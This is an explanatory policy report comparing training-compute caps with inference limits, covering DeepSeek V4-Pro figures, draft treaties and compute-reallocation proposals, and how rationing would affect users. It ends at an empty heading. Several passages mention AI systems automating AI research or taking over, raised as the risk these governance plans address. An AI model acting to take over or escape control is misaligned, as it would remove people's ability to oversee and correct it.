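# Why limits on AI inference restrict its benefits in ways that training caps do not

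## What do a training cap and an inference limit each restrict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants use computation at two stages, training and inference. Training creates a model or changes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer does this before the public sees the model. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions, and it takes place every time somebody asks the model something.

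Governments that regulate AI by its use of computation have so far focused almost entirely on training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the European Union's AI Act, a revoked United States executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them contains an obligation tied to inference. The thresholds in such rules trigger duties, such as reporting. Most proposals to slow AI development go further and would impose a training cap, a ceiling on the total computation used to train one model. Some would add an inference limit, which here means any rule that restricts the computation available for running models.

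### One model, from training to daily use

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the same year. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word, and developers count both a model's input and its output in tokens. In pre-training, the first stage of training, DeepSeek ran 33 trillion tokens through the model, or roughly 25 trillion words. The model predicted each next token, and the training software adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. In post-training, which is further training of an existing model, DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

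FLOP measures total computation by counting arithmetic operations. Inference uses only a forward pass, in which each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so V4-Pro needs about 2 × 49 billion, or 10^11, FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) puts the backward pass at twice the computation of the forward pass, so training takes three times as much computation per token as inference. Training on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP, excluding post-training and the extra work that very long texts require. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a single H100 running at full speed would need about 300 years.

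DeepSeek did the pre-training run once, producing a file of parameters that it put online for others to download. Each use of the file takes far less computation, but that computation has to be done again every time. An exchange of 1,000 tokens, including question and answer, takes about 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 could in theory do in a tenth of a second. Real systems are slower, partly because they spend time moving data in and out of memory. About 100 billion such exchanges would use as much computation as the pre-training run.

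*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) writes the lifetime computation of a model as a sum of this kind:

lifetime computation = training + (inference per token × tokens served)

Training compute is fixed once training ends, while inference compute grows for as long as people use the model and can quickly overtake training compute if the model is popular. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, according to the V3 paper as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed the cost of serving V3 together with R1, its sibling model for step-by-step reasoning. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports $87,072 a day at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That is about 43,500 chip-hours a day, or some 1,800 chips running around the clock, and at that rate serving would match the V3 training run in 64 days. The real crossing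 point probably came later, because the budget usually quoted for V3 omits the training of R1, whose outputs helped to train V3 (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, 2025). For AI more broadly, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) repeats a reported ratio of one part training to four parts inference and predicts that the share of inference will rise.

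A training cap limits the compute used to train a model, so it restricts the developer in the months before the model exists. An inference limit restricts the compute used to run the model, which affects everyone who uses it afterwards. Training also requires far more hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it.

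### Totals and rates

FLOP is a total number of operations, like a distance, while FLOP/s is the number performed each second, like a speed. Proposals sometimes use both. For example, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay that argues against building AI systems more capable than people, suggests two starting limits in its chapter *How to not build AGI*: 10^27 FLOP on the total and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a system runs. A system running at the full permitted speed would perform 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and about three times as many in a year.

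So neither number can replace the other. A total does not limit how fast anyone may use it, and a rate does not limit how much work accumulates if the machine keeps running. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates caps on total operations from caps on hardware for much the same reason, because researchers with a fixed set of chips can run them for longer.

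A cap on the total suits training because a training run ends. Inference has no natural end, so a cap on total inference must cover a set period, such as a day or a year. It then limits the average rate over that period, which is less strict than a speed limit. A company with a monthly allowance could use what it saved at night to serve heavy demand at noon, which a speed limit would not allow.

### Three kinds of inference limit

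A per-system speed limit restricts the FLOP/s that one AI system may use, so its effect depends on what counts as one system. Casper and colleagues distinguish an AI model, which is the trained network, from an AI system, which is one or more models combined with other software to accomplish a task. Aguirre's *Appendixes* use a stricter, causal test, in which a computation counts towards an output only if changing the computation could have changed the output. The rate is the computation that counts towards the next output divided by the time since the last one. Under this definition, a thousand copies of V4-Pro answering a thousand unrelated people would be measured separately, but their computation would be added together if they worked jointly on one problem.

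An inference limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is far above ordinary use. A person who receives 50 tokens a second from V4-Pro uses about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one twenty-millionth of the limit. But for a model running at a steady rate, Aguirre allows the speed of the whole cluster to be used as an approximation, and one cluster may serve many unrelated people. By his conversion, 10^18 FLOP/s is roughly 1,000 H100 chips, so the limit would be about 100,000. DeepSeek's roughly 1,800 chips in early 2025 were far below that, but a larger provider could reach the limit if a regulator treated its whole fleet as one system.

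An aggregate limit instead restricts the total computation that a company, a country or the world may use to run models. One enormous problem and ten million small requests would all draw on the same allowance. Aguirre describes hardware that could enforce such a quota through what he calls metered inference. A chip would perform a licensed amount of work and then stop until a "governor" gave permission for more.

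Regulators could also limit inference indirectly by restricting what it needs, namely chips, electricity or data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found caps on chip production in two of them and export controls on AI chips in three. These measures are meant to control dangerous development, but the chips that train a model can usually serve it too. Heim and Koessler noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that thresholds on owning computing infrastructure likewise cover both deployment and training. Whoever holds the scarce chips then decides which of the two to cut. An indirect limit also tends to act slowly. A cap on new chips leaves existing ones running, so users notice it only as their demand outgrows the stock.

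Inference limits differ from training caps in what a regulator has to examine. A training cap applies to a model, and a regulator can check compliance once, when the training run ends. Toby Ord observes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a threshold that counts inference depends on both the model and how it is used, and he expects it to be harder to apply. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers requiring cloud providers to track the use of large amounts of inference, and calls this more intrusive than monitoring large training runs because someone has to learn what the computation is for.

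### When a limit binds

A limit is binding only if it is lower than what users would otherwise consume, so that they have to give up some use.

Suppose a company serves V4-Pro and its customers want a trillion tokens a day. That takes about 10^23 FLOP a day, the output of nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents at full speed (an H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100 chip). An aggregate limit of 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day would not affect these customers. With a limit of 5 × 10^22, the company would have to turn away half of their use, or half a trillion tokens a day.

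A fixed legal limit can start or stop restricting a company as demand and software change. If demand at this company slightly more than doubled, the generous limit would begin to restrict it. Better software has the opposite effect. DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2. A service that reads very long documents could therefore process about 3.7 times as many tokens under the same limit after switching from V3.2 to V4-Pro.

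Whether a training cap restricts a model also depends on where the cap is set. V4-Pro's pre-training used about 10^25 FLOP, so a cap of 10^27 would have allowed it and a cap of 10^24 would have forbidden it.

A training cap could also make an inference limit more restrictive. Developers can, up to a point, make a smaller model perform like a bigger one by using more compute on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can typically replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Developers under a strict training cap would have reason to make that trade. They would then need more inference, and might reach a limit that had not constrained them before.

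### The asymmetry claim

A training cap withholds models that do not yet exist, but people can keep using existing models, and more people may start to. A binding inference limit withdraws or rations services that people already have. As soon as it takes effect, there is too little computation to meet existing users' demand, and somebody has to decide who gets it and for what. A training cap requires no such decision, because one person's use of an existing model does not reduce how much anyone else is allowed to use.

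Advocates of training caps rely on this difference. Barnett recommends that a regime of restraint allow continued inference on existing systems, "reducing the material and political costs of restraint". Aguirre, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, argues that people have barely begun to exploit the systems they already have. If he is right, the benefits of AI could keep growing for some time under a training cap.

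A training cap can also prevent benefits. A model that nobody was allowed to build might have been worth more than everything an inference limit takes away. The claim is that the two restrictions differ in which benefits are lost, how soon, and whether anyone must ration what remains.

The argument also depends on the inference limit constraining general use. A per-system speed limit high enough to stop only the largest concentrations of computation could leave nearly every user unaffected.

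The training cap has to let existing models keep running. Barnett's plan permits this because he judges that today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous. He accepts that if a developer did train a catastrophically dangerous model, authorities would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters. The cap must also allow whatever post-training an existing model needs to stay useful, because a strict enough definition of "training" could block updates to a service that people depend on.

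Inspectors need to tell training from inference to stop one and allow the other, and training's heavier energy use currently helps them do so. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that the boundary may become unreliable as fine-tuning and long-running inference grow more powerful. If rival states came to distrust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to power off the chips and let inspectors confirm it. Users would then lose existing services under a rule meant to restrict only new models.

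The claim also depends on how long a training cap lasts, because the baseline for both rules is what people have now. The longer the cap lasts, the more of what people lose consists of models they would have been using daily by then, and the less fair that baseline becomes.

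## How do current proposals treat the use of existing models?

Advocates of slowing AI often tell the public that today's products would stay. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now. Most of the detailed proposals also aim to keep existing models available, but their rules may not achieve this, because the chips that train models also serve customers, and because rules about speed or safety can apply to models already in use.

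### Old models on monitored chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications".

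The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. Only processes that optimise a model's parameters count as training runs, so companies could keep serving DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although nobody could repeat its pre-training.

There is also a practical reason to let old models keep running. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, and Scher and colleagues judge it infeasible to stop people from running those. They think governments could prevent large modifications, however, so the draft separately caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. For V4-Pro, that would allow about 340 billion tokens of further training, or 1% of the amount used in pre-training. Any update above 10^22 FLOP, about 34 billion tokens, would also require advance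 disclosure of the code and data, methods from an approved list, and written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The draft affects inference mainly through its rules on chips. Article V requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be housed within 120 days in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. The notes to the article give "running old models" as an example of a permitted activity.

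The limit of 16 chips is based largely on training. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24, which makes a secret run impractical. In theory, the same chips could run V4-Pro for about 3,000 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, although real systems would serve fewer. So a university or a medium-sized firm might run a published model for its own staff without any monitoring, while a large commercial provider could not. Scher and colleagues say that the limit may have to be lowered, for example to eight, and the treaty body's director could change it immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk.

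None of these thresholds caps the number of tokens a company may serve. The draft can still reduce the supply of inference, most directly when inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing. Their first task is to establish whether a cluster is running existing models or training new ones. Putting chips in a few places also lets inspectors confirm that chips are off if they are not safe to use. Scher and colleagues expect better controls built into the chips to permit "greater use of AI chips for safe applications", which implies less use until such controls exist. They estimate that this may take years. In the meantime, a provider could lose capacity because of weak monitoring, even if its customers only asked for translations.

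Supply could also fall at the chip production stage. Under Article VI, inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any plant where tracking was not feasible or not yet in place would stop production until the treaty body accepted the arrangements. As with any cap on new chips, users would feel a stoppage only as demand grew. A provider that ran short could not quickly bring in spare chips from elsewhere, since any transfer would require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval.

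Scher and colleagues considered a harsher plan, in which governments would decommission the chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft instead keeps the chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement could move much faster and others would have less warning. They accepted that risk partly to preserve the safe use of existing models.

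The team also makes the exemption for inference conditional on governments stopping "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". As in Barnett's plan, a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running would require controls on inference too. The team adds that a model that could substantially automate AI development would also require them. The condition may already be harder to meet than it was in November 2025. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI found its Astra model extremely good at hacking, paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, and released the model although testers could not tell whether it was safe. Governments that adopted the draft now would have to decide whether such a model belongs among the "current, safe" applications. If they decided it did not, they would end up withdrawing a service under a treaty written to restrict training.

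### A ceiling on speed

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the MIRI team's. Unlike the MIRI team, he also limits inference, to 10^20 FLOP/s per system, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents. The effect on ordinary users depends on whether a cluster that serves millions of unrelated people counts as one system.

Under Aguirre's causal definition, unrelated requests do not count together toward the limit, because they do not affect one another's answers. A provider could run a million chips on such requests and still be far below the limit.

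However, the definition places the burden of proof on the provider. *Keep the Future Human* tells whoever does the accounting to assume a connection wherever an earlier computation has a physical path to a later one, unless there is a clear reason to think they are independent. Requests that pass through the same chips have such a path. A provider of separate chats could probably show that its software keeps them apart. Independence would be harder to show for a service whose agents read one another's output or write to a shared memory.

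The result changes if regulators use Aguirre's approximation and count the speed of the whole cluster. In theory, the limit would then allow 20 million people to read from V4-Pro at once. The largest services might exceed that, and in practice they would reach the limit with fewer users, because the approximation counts a chip's full speed even while it waits for data. But a provider could avoid the problem by splitting its fleet into several clusters, and its customers might not notice.

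A table of risk tiers in the appendices suggests a stricter reading. The top tier covers "any model" that exceeds either threshold and bans its deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap. If regulators counted every copy of a model together, a provider could not stay under the speed limit by splitting its fleet into separate systems. The limit would apply to the combined speed of all the copies, so a model could exceed it just by being popular. The provider would then have to turn customers away, slow the service for everyone or spread customers over different models.

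Aguirre probably does not intend this strict reading. The causal definition, which traces which computation affects which output, would have little point if the regulator counted the whole fleet anyway. The table's wording is also ambiguous. The ban covers a model that "also" exceeds the numbers, and it directly follows a tier for systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it may apply only to those systems. But a legislator who copied the numbers without the causal definition could produce the strict version by accident.

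Other parts of the plan would affect deployed models well below the ceiling. A model strong in two of the three qualities would need independent audits and a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. National authorities would have to approve the safety case wherever people could use the model. The table does not exempt models already on the market. The plan would also make operators of highly general, capable and autonomous systems liable for harm regardless of fault. One exemption covers models that use no more than a tenth of each cap, which for inference is 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A large service above that limit would have to qualify for another exemption, for instance by showing that its model cannot act without close human involvement, or accept the liability and presumably charge users for it.

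The order of the steps also matters to users. In the example in *Keep the Future Human*, the American government first asks companies to stop only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, high-speed clusters of roughly 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission from the remote "governor", whether they were training or serving. Later, an international agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms. A hundredfold reduction would bring the inference cap down to about 1,000 H100s, fewer than DeepSeek was using to serve its models in early 2025. On the whole-cluster reading, even a mid-sized provider would then exceed the limit.

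### Moving computation to customers

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, takes the opposite approach and protects customers' use by setting a minimum share for it. In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking for the means to pace development, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options for the American government.

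The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend 100% of their computation on inference for outside customers. A milder option would require, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published code and results, leaving up to 5% for everything else. Both options require a minimum share of computation for customers' inference, whereas an inference limit would cap that inference.

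The remaining two options do not use fixed shares. One would let companies use a model in their own AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. This would restrict only the developer's inference, so customers might for a while have a newer model than the company's own researchers were allowed to use. The other would limit risk, for example to less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging the risk. Lifland and colleagues regard this as the best regime in principle but the hardest to run well.

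*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, replaces the floor with a cap on the share of a company's computation that goes into capabilities R&D, its work on making more capable models. It defines this as anything with a positive effect on capabilities, including training better models, running experiments, generating training data and any internal inference that supports these. Unlike the MIRI draft, the rule therefore does not depend on distinguishing training from inference. The same coding agent on the same chips would count toward the cap when improving the company's next model but not when writing software for a customer.

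The proposal illustrates the shift with an invented company:

| Use of computation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

With the same number of chips, this company's customers would receive about 2.7 times as much inference as before. The cap alone would not guarantee that, because the company could use the freed chips for safety research or leave them idle. Customers could also receive less inference even with a larger share of the chips. If slower progress led the company to own only a third of the chips it would otherwise have had, 51% of the smaller fleet would be slightly less than 19% of the bigger one.

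Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for the period when AI systems do AI research themselves and progress accelerates sharply. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. The estimate also assumes a stricter rule than the illustrated one, which leaves about 20% for capabilities work, so the one-year delay and the 51% for customers describe different policies.

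Going from 64% to 15% is roughly a fourfold cut, and a year may look like a small return on it. One explanation is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's computation. A company that gives up a large share then loses less ground than one might expect, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a separate modelling exercise from July 2026, makes a related assumption:

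growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty

Further progress gets harder as the software improves, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. A company with less computation advances more slowly, so it works on easier problems for longer, which partly offsets the cut. The exercise probably understates the effect of a real tenfold cut, because it assumes that a project never has to restart training from scratch. It is unclear whether the one-year estimate rests on similar assumptions.

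One drawback of the arrangement for customers would be less privacy. Any such cap requires proof of what the chips are doing, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers audited reports necessary for nearly every plan short of shutting chips off. The proposal's website, which credits Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), describes the records that companies would keep. For each piece of customer work, they would record the user's account, the model, the number of tokens and the transcript, except where the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data. The auditor needs this detail because companies could disguise research as customer service. In the example, a company already trains on a tenth of its customer work, or 2% of all its computation. With additional safeguards, Dean and Larsen think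 auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computation, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

Two other proposals also put the burden on developers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 essay, recommends a hard cap and a progressive tax on the computation that companies use for internal R&D. It finds significant downsides in taxes on tokens, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training. A token tax would make every use of an existing model more expensive, and a moratorium would limit the capacity to run it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes the criterion that any intervention should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally speed it up. They worry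 that without preparation a political backlash could lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### What comes after the first year

Reallocation is meant to be a first step. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable regime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) names two candidates for an international deal, the MIRI draft, which he calls Plan S, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Customers might therefore gain computation under reallocation and later come under a treaty that could halt chip production.

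Under Plan A, by contrast, the United States and China would agree to pause software progress on the brink of an intelligence explosion while building massive amounts of computing capacity, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. This is the reverse of an indirect inference limit, and existing models could become far more plentiful if the two governments let the public use the new chips. Forethought objects that the same chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. Plan A therefore carries more of the risk that the MIRI team accepted when it left existing chips in place.

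### Taking computation from customers

All of these plans try to avoid reducing service to customers, except as a side effect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that always requires the smaller sacrifice. In his economic model, a company divides its computation among capability research, safety research and serving customers, so extra computation for safety research must come from one of the other two uses. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but may take only a limited amount of service from customers and may not delay any new capability beyond a deadline.

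If the extra computation comes from customers, they lose service now, but new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers gain time before each new capability appears, but better models arrive later and customers lose the services those models would have provided. Which source causes the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from the completed models. If that gain is above a certain threshold, Gan finds that the loss is smallest when all of the extra computation comes from customers. Below the threshold, the loss is smaller if capability research is cut as well.

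In his baseline case, taking computation from customers early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with the lower starting figure. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions and the reductions depend on how he calibrated the model, so neither is a forecast. The results also depend on deadlines that exclude a long halt of the kind MIRI wants. Still, they challenge the idea that users always lose less when limits spare their existing access. Someone who expects the next models to be far more valuable than the present ones could prefer a temporary loss of inference to a long training cap.

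### The proposals compared

The training caps in the MIRI draft and Aguirre's proposal would not by themselves shut down a finished model. The proposals differ more in how they treat the chips that run such a model, and in whether they count a developer's own inference separately from its customers'.

| Proposal | Training | Customers' use of existing models | Developers' own use |
|---|---|---|---|
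| Scher and colleagues | Bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 | Continues, on monitored chips if the cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents; supply falls if chips must go off or production stops | Restrictions on research towards superintelligence also cover work done with existing models |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Bans runs above 10^27 FLOP | Continues below 10^20 FLOP/s per system, with approval for stronger models | Same speed limit as for customers |
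| Lifland and colleagues, minimum shares | Competes for what the minimum shares leave over | At least 70% of computation, or 100% in a pause | About 5% outside customer service and published safety research |
| Larsen and Dean | No ceiling per run; counts towards the cap on capabilities R&D | Rises from 19% to 51% in the example | Inference for capabilities R&D counts towards the same cap; safety work does not |
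| Gan, customer-funded case | Continues on schedule | Falls, most sharply at the start | Safety research gains what customers lose |

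## How does an inference limit reach the people who use AI?

In practice, which customers lose service under an inference limit depends on how providers divide what remains. Gan's model leaves this out because it represents lost service as a single quantity.

A trained model does not wear out from answering questions, so V4-Pro could serve a billion people as well as it serves ten if somebody supplied enough chips. But chip time is limited, and a chip working on one person's answer has less time for everyone else's. Under a binding limit on total inference, one person's extra use therefore leaves less for others.

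There is a little slack. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory, and one reading can serve a whole batch of requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, short requests on a single chip:

time per token = the larger of (size of the parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × number of parameters × requests in the batch ÷ arithmetic speed)

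On an H100, computing time and memory-reading time are equal at a batch of roughly 300 requests. Up to that number, an additional user hardly slows the others, because the chip's processors would otherwise sit idle while data arrives from memory. Beyond it, each additional user makes everyone's answer take longer. Large providers already have good reason to fill their batches, so customers could not expect much relief from fuller batches under a binding limit.

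### What one cluster can serve

As an illustration, take a company that an aggregate limit restricts to a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. (The number is Aguirre's, but he applies it to one system and not to a whole company.) The company serves a model with 100 billion active parameters, which is the deliberately high figure that Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* assumes for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such a model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the chips achieve 20% of their peak speed, the cluster produces:

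(10^20 × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 10^8 tokens per second

That is about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, enough for 8.6 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, or roughly one for every person on Earth. The same supply would cover only 1.7 million agent tasks of 5 million tokens each. In an agent task, a model works through many steps on its own, for instance to rewrite software.

Recent frontier training takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), which equals about 58 days of this cluster's service. Training would take the same chips only 23 to 39 days, because it often achieves 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI. A government that prevented one such run would free the cluster for that long.

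The 20% is an assumption, but DeepSeek's records support it. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces more of the company's disclosure on serving V3 and R1. Over one day in February 2025, the two models received 608 billion tokens of input, of which 342 billion were already cached from earlier work, and wrote 168 billion tokens of output. With 37 billion active parameters, processing the uncached input and the output took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek's roughly 1,800 chips had about the H100's arithmetic speed, so they achieved roughly 20% of their peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes 10% for GPT-4o, and that rate would halve the cluster's output.

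The estimate leaves out a lot. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses a similar method and notes that it omits memory limits and attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. These omissions matter most for long documents. Epoch AI estimates that a typical GPT-4o query uses 0.3 watt-hours, one with 10,000 tokens of input about 2.5, and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40.

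The estimate also treats all tokens alike. A chip can read many input tokens at once but must write output one token at a time, so it sits idle for much of the time it spends on output. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) assumes that chips achieve a fiftieth of their training utilisation when they write output. Agents often reread the same files, which a provider can cache, so the cluster might handle considerably more than 1.7 million agent tasks.

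Memory alone can change a chip's output several times over. In SemiAnalysis' tests of R1 at 50 tokens a second per user, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74.2 tokens a second per chip, and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The tests ran on different dates with different software, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Still, a limit measured in H100-equivalents would count the two chips as equal.

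### Sharing out a 30% cut

Suppose that a new limit cuts the cluster's supply by 30%, to about 6 trillion tokens a day. Suppose also that the old supply exactly met the demand of two groups, which each used half of the tokens. The first group was 432 million people who each wanted ten answers of 1,000 tokens, and the second was 864,000 people who each ran one agent task.

The company could raise its price until demand fell to the new supply. The users who left would be those willing to pay the least for the service. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a chat user's ten answers cost one cent and an agent task costs $5. If the price rose to $3, the chat user would pay three cents and probably stay, but users would stop running any agent task worth less than $15 to them.

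Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, and under an inference limit a company may well drop answers that earn nothing before it drops a paying customer's agent. OpenAI made a similar commercial choice in spring 2026, when demand for agents exceeded the supply of chips even though no law limited inference. It closed its video app Sora partly to free computation for coding and business products, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times that April.

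The cost of renting Nvidia's newest chips rose 48% in two months during that shortage. AI companies had reason to absorb such increases because they were competing fiercely for users. A limit on the whole industry would weaken that incentive, since rivals would be short of computation too. The companies would also keep the extra revenue from higher prices, unless the government taxed it or sold the allowances.

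If providers ration access with a queue and supply stays 30% below demand, the wait grows until enough people who cannot wait give up. Someone who needs an answer during a meeting goes without, while someone whose agent works overnight may hardly notice. Moving work to quiet hours can absorb part of a cut. DeepSeek needed 278 eight-chip servers at its daily peak but only 227 on average, and The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, temporarily doubled usage allowances at off-peak times. A provider can also get more total tokens from its chips by generating each user's text more slowly.

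Without an orderly queue, a shortage can turn into outages. Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with the 13 minutes that the usual standard for cloud services would allow. One software company, Retool, moved its agents to OpenAI as a result. Under an industry-wide limit, OpenAI might have been just as short of computing capacity.

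Equal quotas protect light users. If the company in the example allowed everyone up to 2 million tokens a day, none of the chat users would notice, and the whole cut would fall on the agent users, who make up 0.2% of customers. Each agent user would lose 60% of the tokens for a task, and perhaps all of the task's value if half-finished work is useless. Willison (2026) describes a real user of this kind, the developer Simon P. Couch, who estimated that his daily use of a coding agent equalled 4,400 typical queries.

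Anthropic introduced tighter quotas for weekday mornings in March 2026, and one user complained that he reached his limit in 45 minutes after not reaching it for weeks. Users also have a reason to get round quotas. PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* reports that Anthropic blocked outside tools that imitated its official software to escape the limits on flat-rate subscriptions. Under a legal limit, providers would have to stop people from opening several accounts each, or the quotas would soon become unequal.

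The company could instead shorten the model's reasoning for every user, giving a chat answer 700 tokens and an agent task 3.5 million. It would turn nobody away, and many users might not know what they had lost, though Anthropic's experience suggests that some would notice. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent from high to medium, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company said it did this because of long delays, not a shortage of chips. Users could restore the higher setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April because users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.

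The 2026 shortage was milder than a legal cut would be, because total service kept growing. Customers on OpenAI's developer platform used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March 2026. Companies could also respond to the shortage by building more data centres, but under a binding limit on total inference, new data centres would not let them provide more service.

### The value of what people give up

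Losing 30% of the tokens need not mean losing 30% of the benefit. Rank every use from the most to the least valuable, and suppose that the value falls in a straight line to zero. That might happen where people use a free service until one more answer is worth nothing to them. If the least valuable uses go first:

share of value lost = (share of use lost)²

A 30% cut that removes the least valuable uses first then loses 9% of the value. A random cut would lose 30%, and one that removed the most valuable uses first would lose 51%. Choosing what to cut helps less where customers pay by the token, because they already skip the least valuable uses. If the least valuable use that people pay for is worth half as much as the best one, even a cut that removes the least valuable uses first loses 23%. The value of actual uses in medicine, science or business will not fall in a straight line, but the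 loss stays below 30% whenever the uses removed are worth less than the average.

Prices are attractive because they sort uses without anyone inspecting them, but they sort by what people will pay, which depends on income as well as need. For example, a tenant who wants help answering an eviction notice might have only 50 cents to spare, while a company might be willing to pay $2 for the same number of tokens to restyle some slides. At a price of $1, only the company would get the tokens.

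This result is efficient when measured in money, because the tenant's use counts as worth only 50 cents. So the loss could be well below 30% when calculated from willingness to pay, even while poor users went without help they badly needed. A government could give those users money or free tokens. It could also reserve some inference for chosen purposes, though someone would have to decide which purposes qualify.

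### Worse answers as well as fewer

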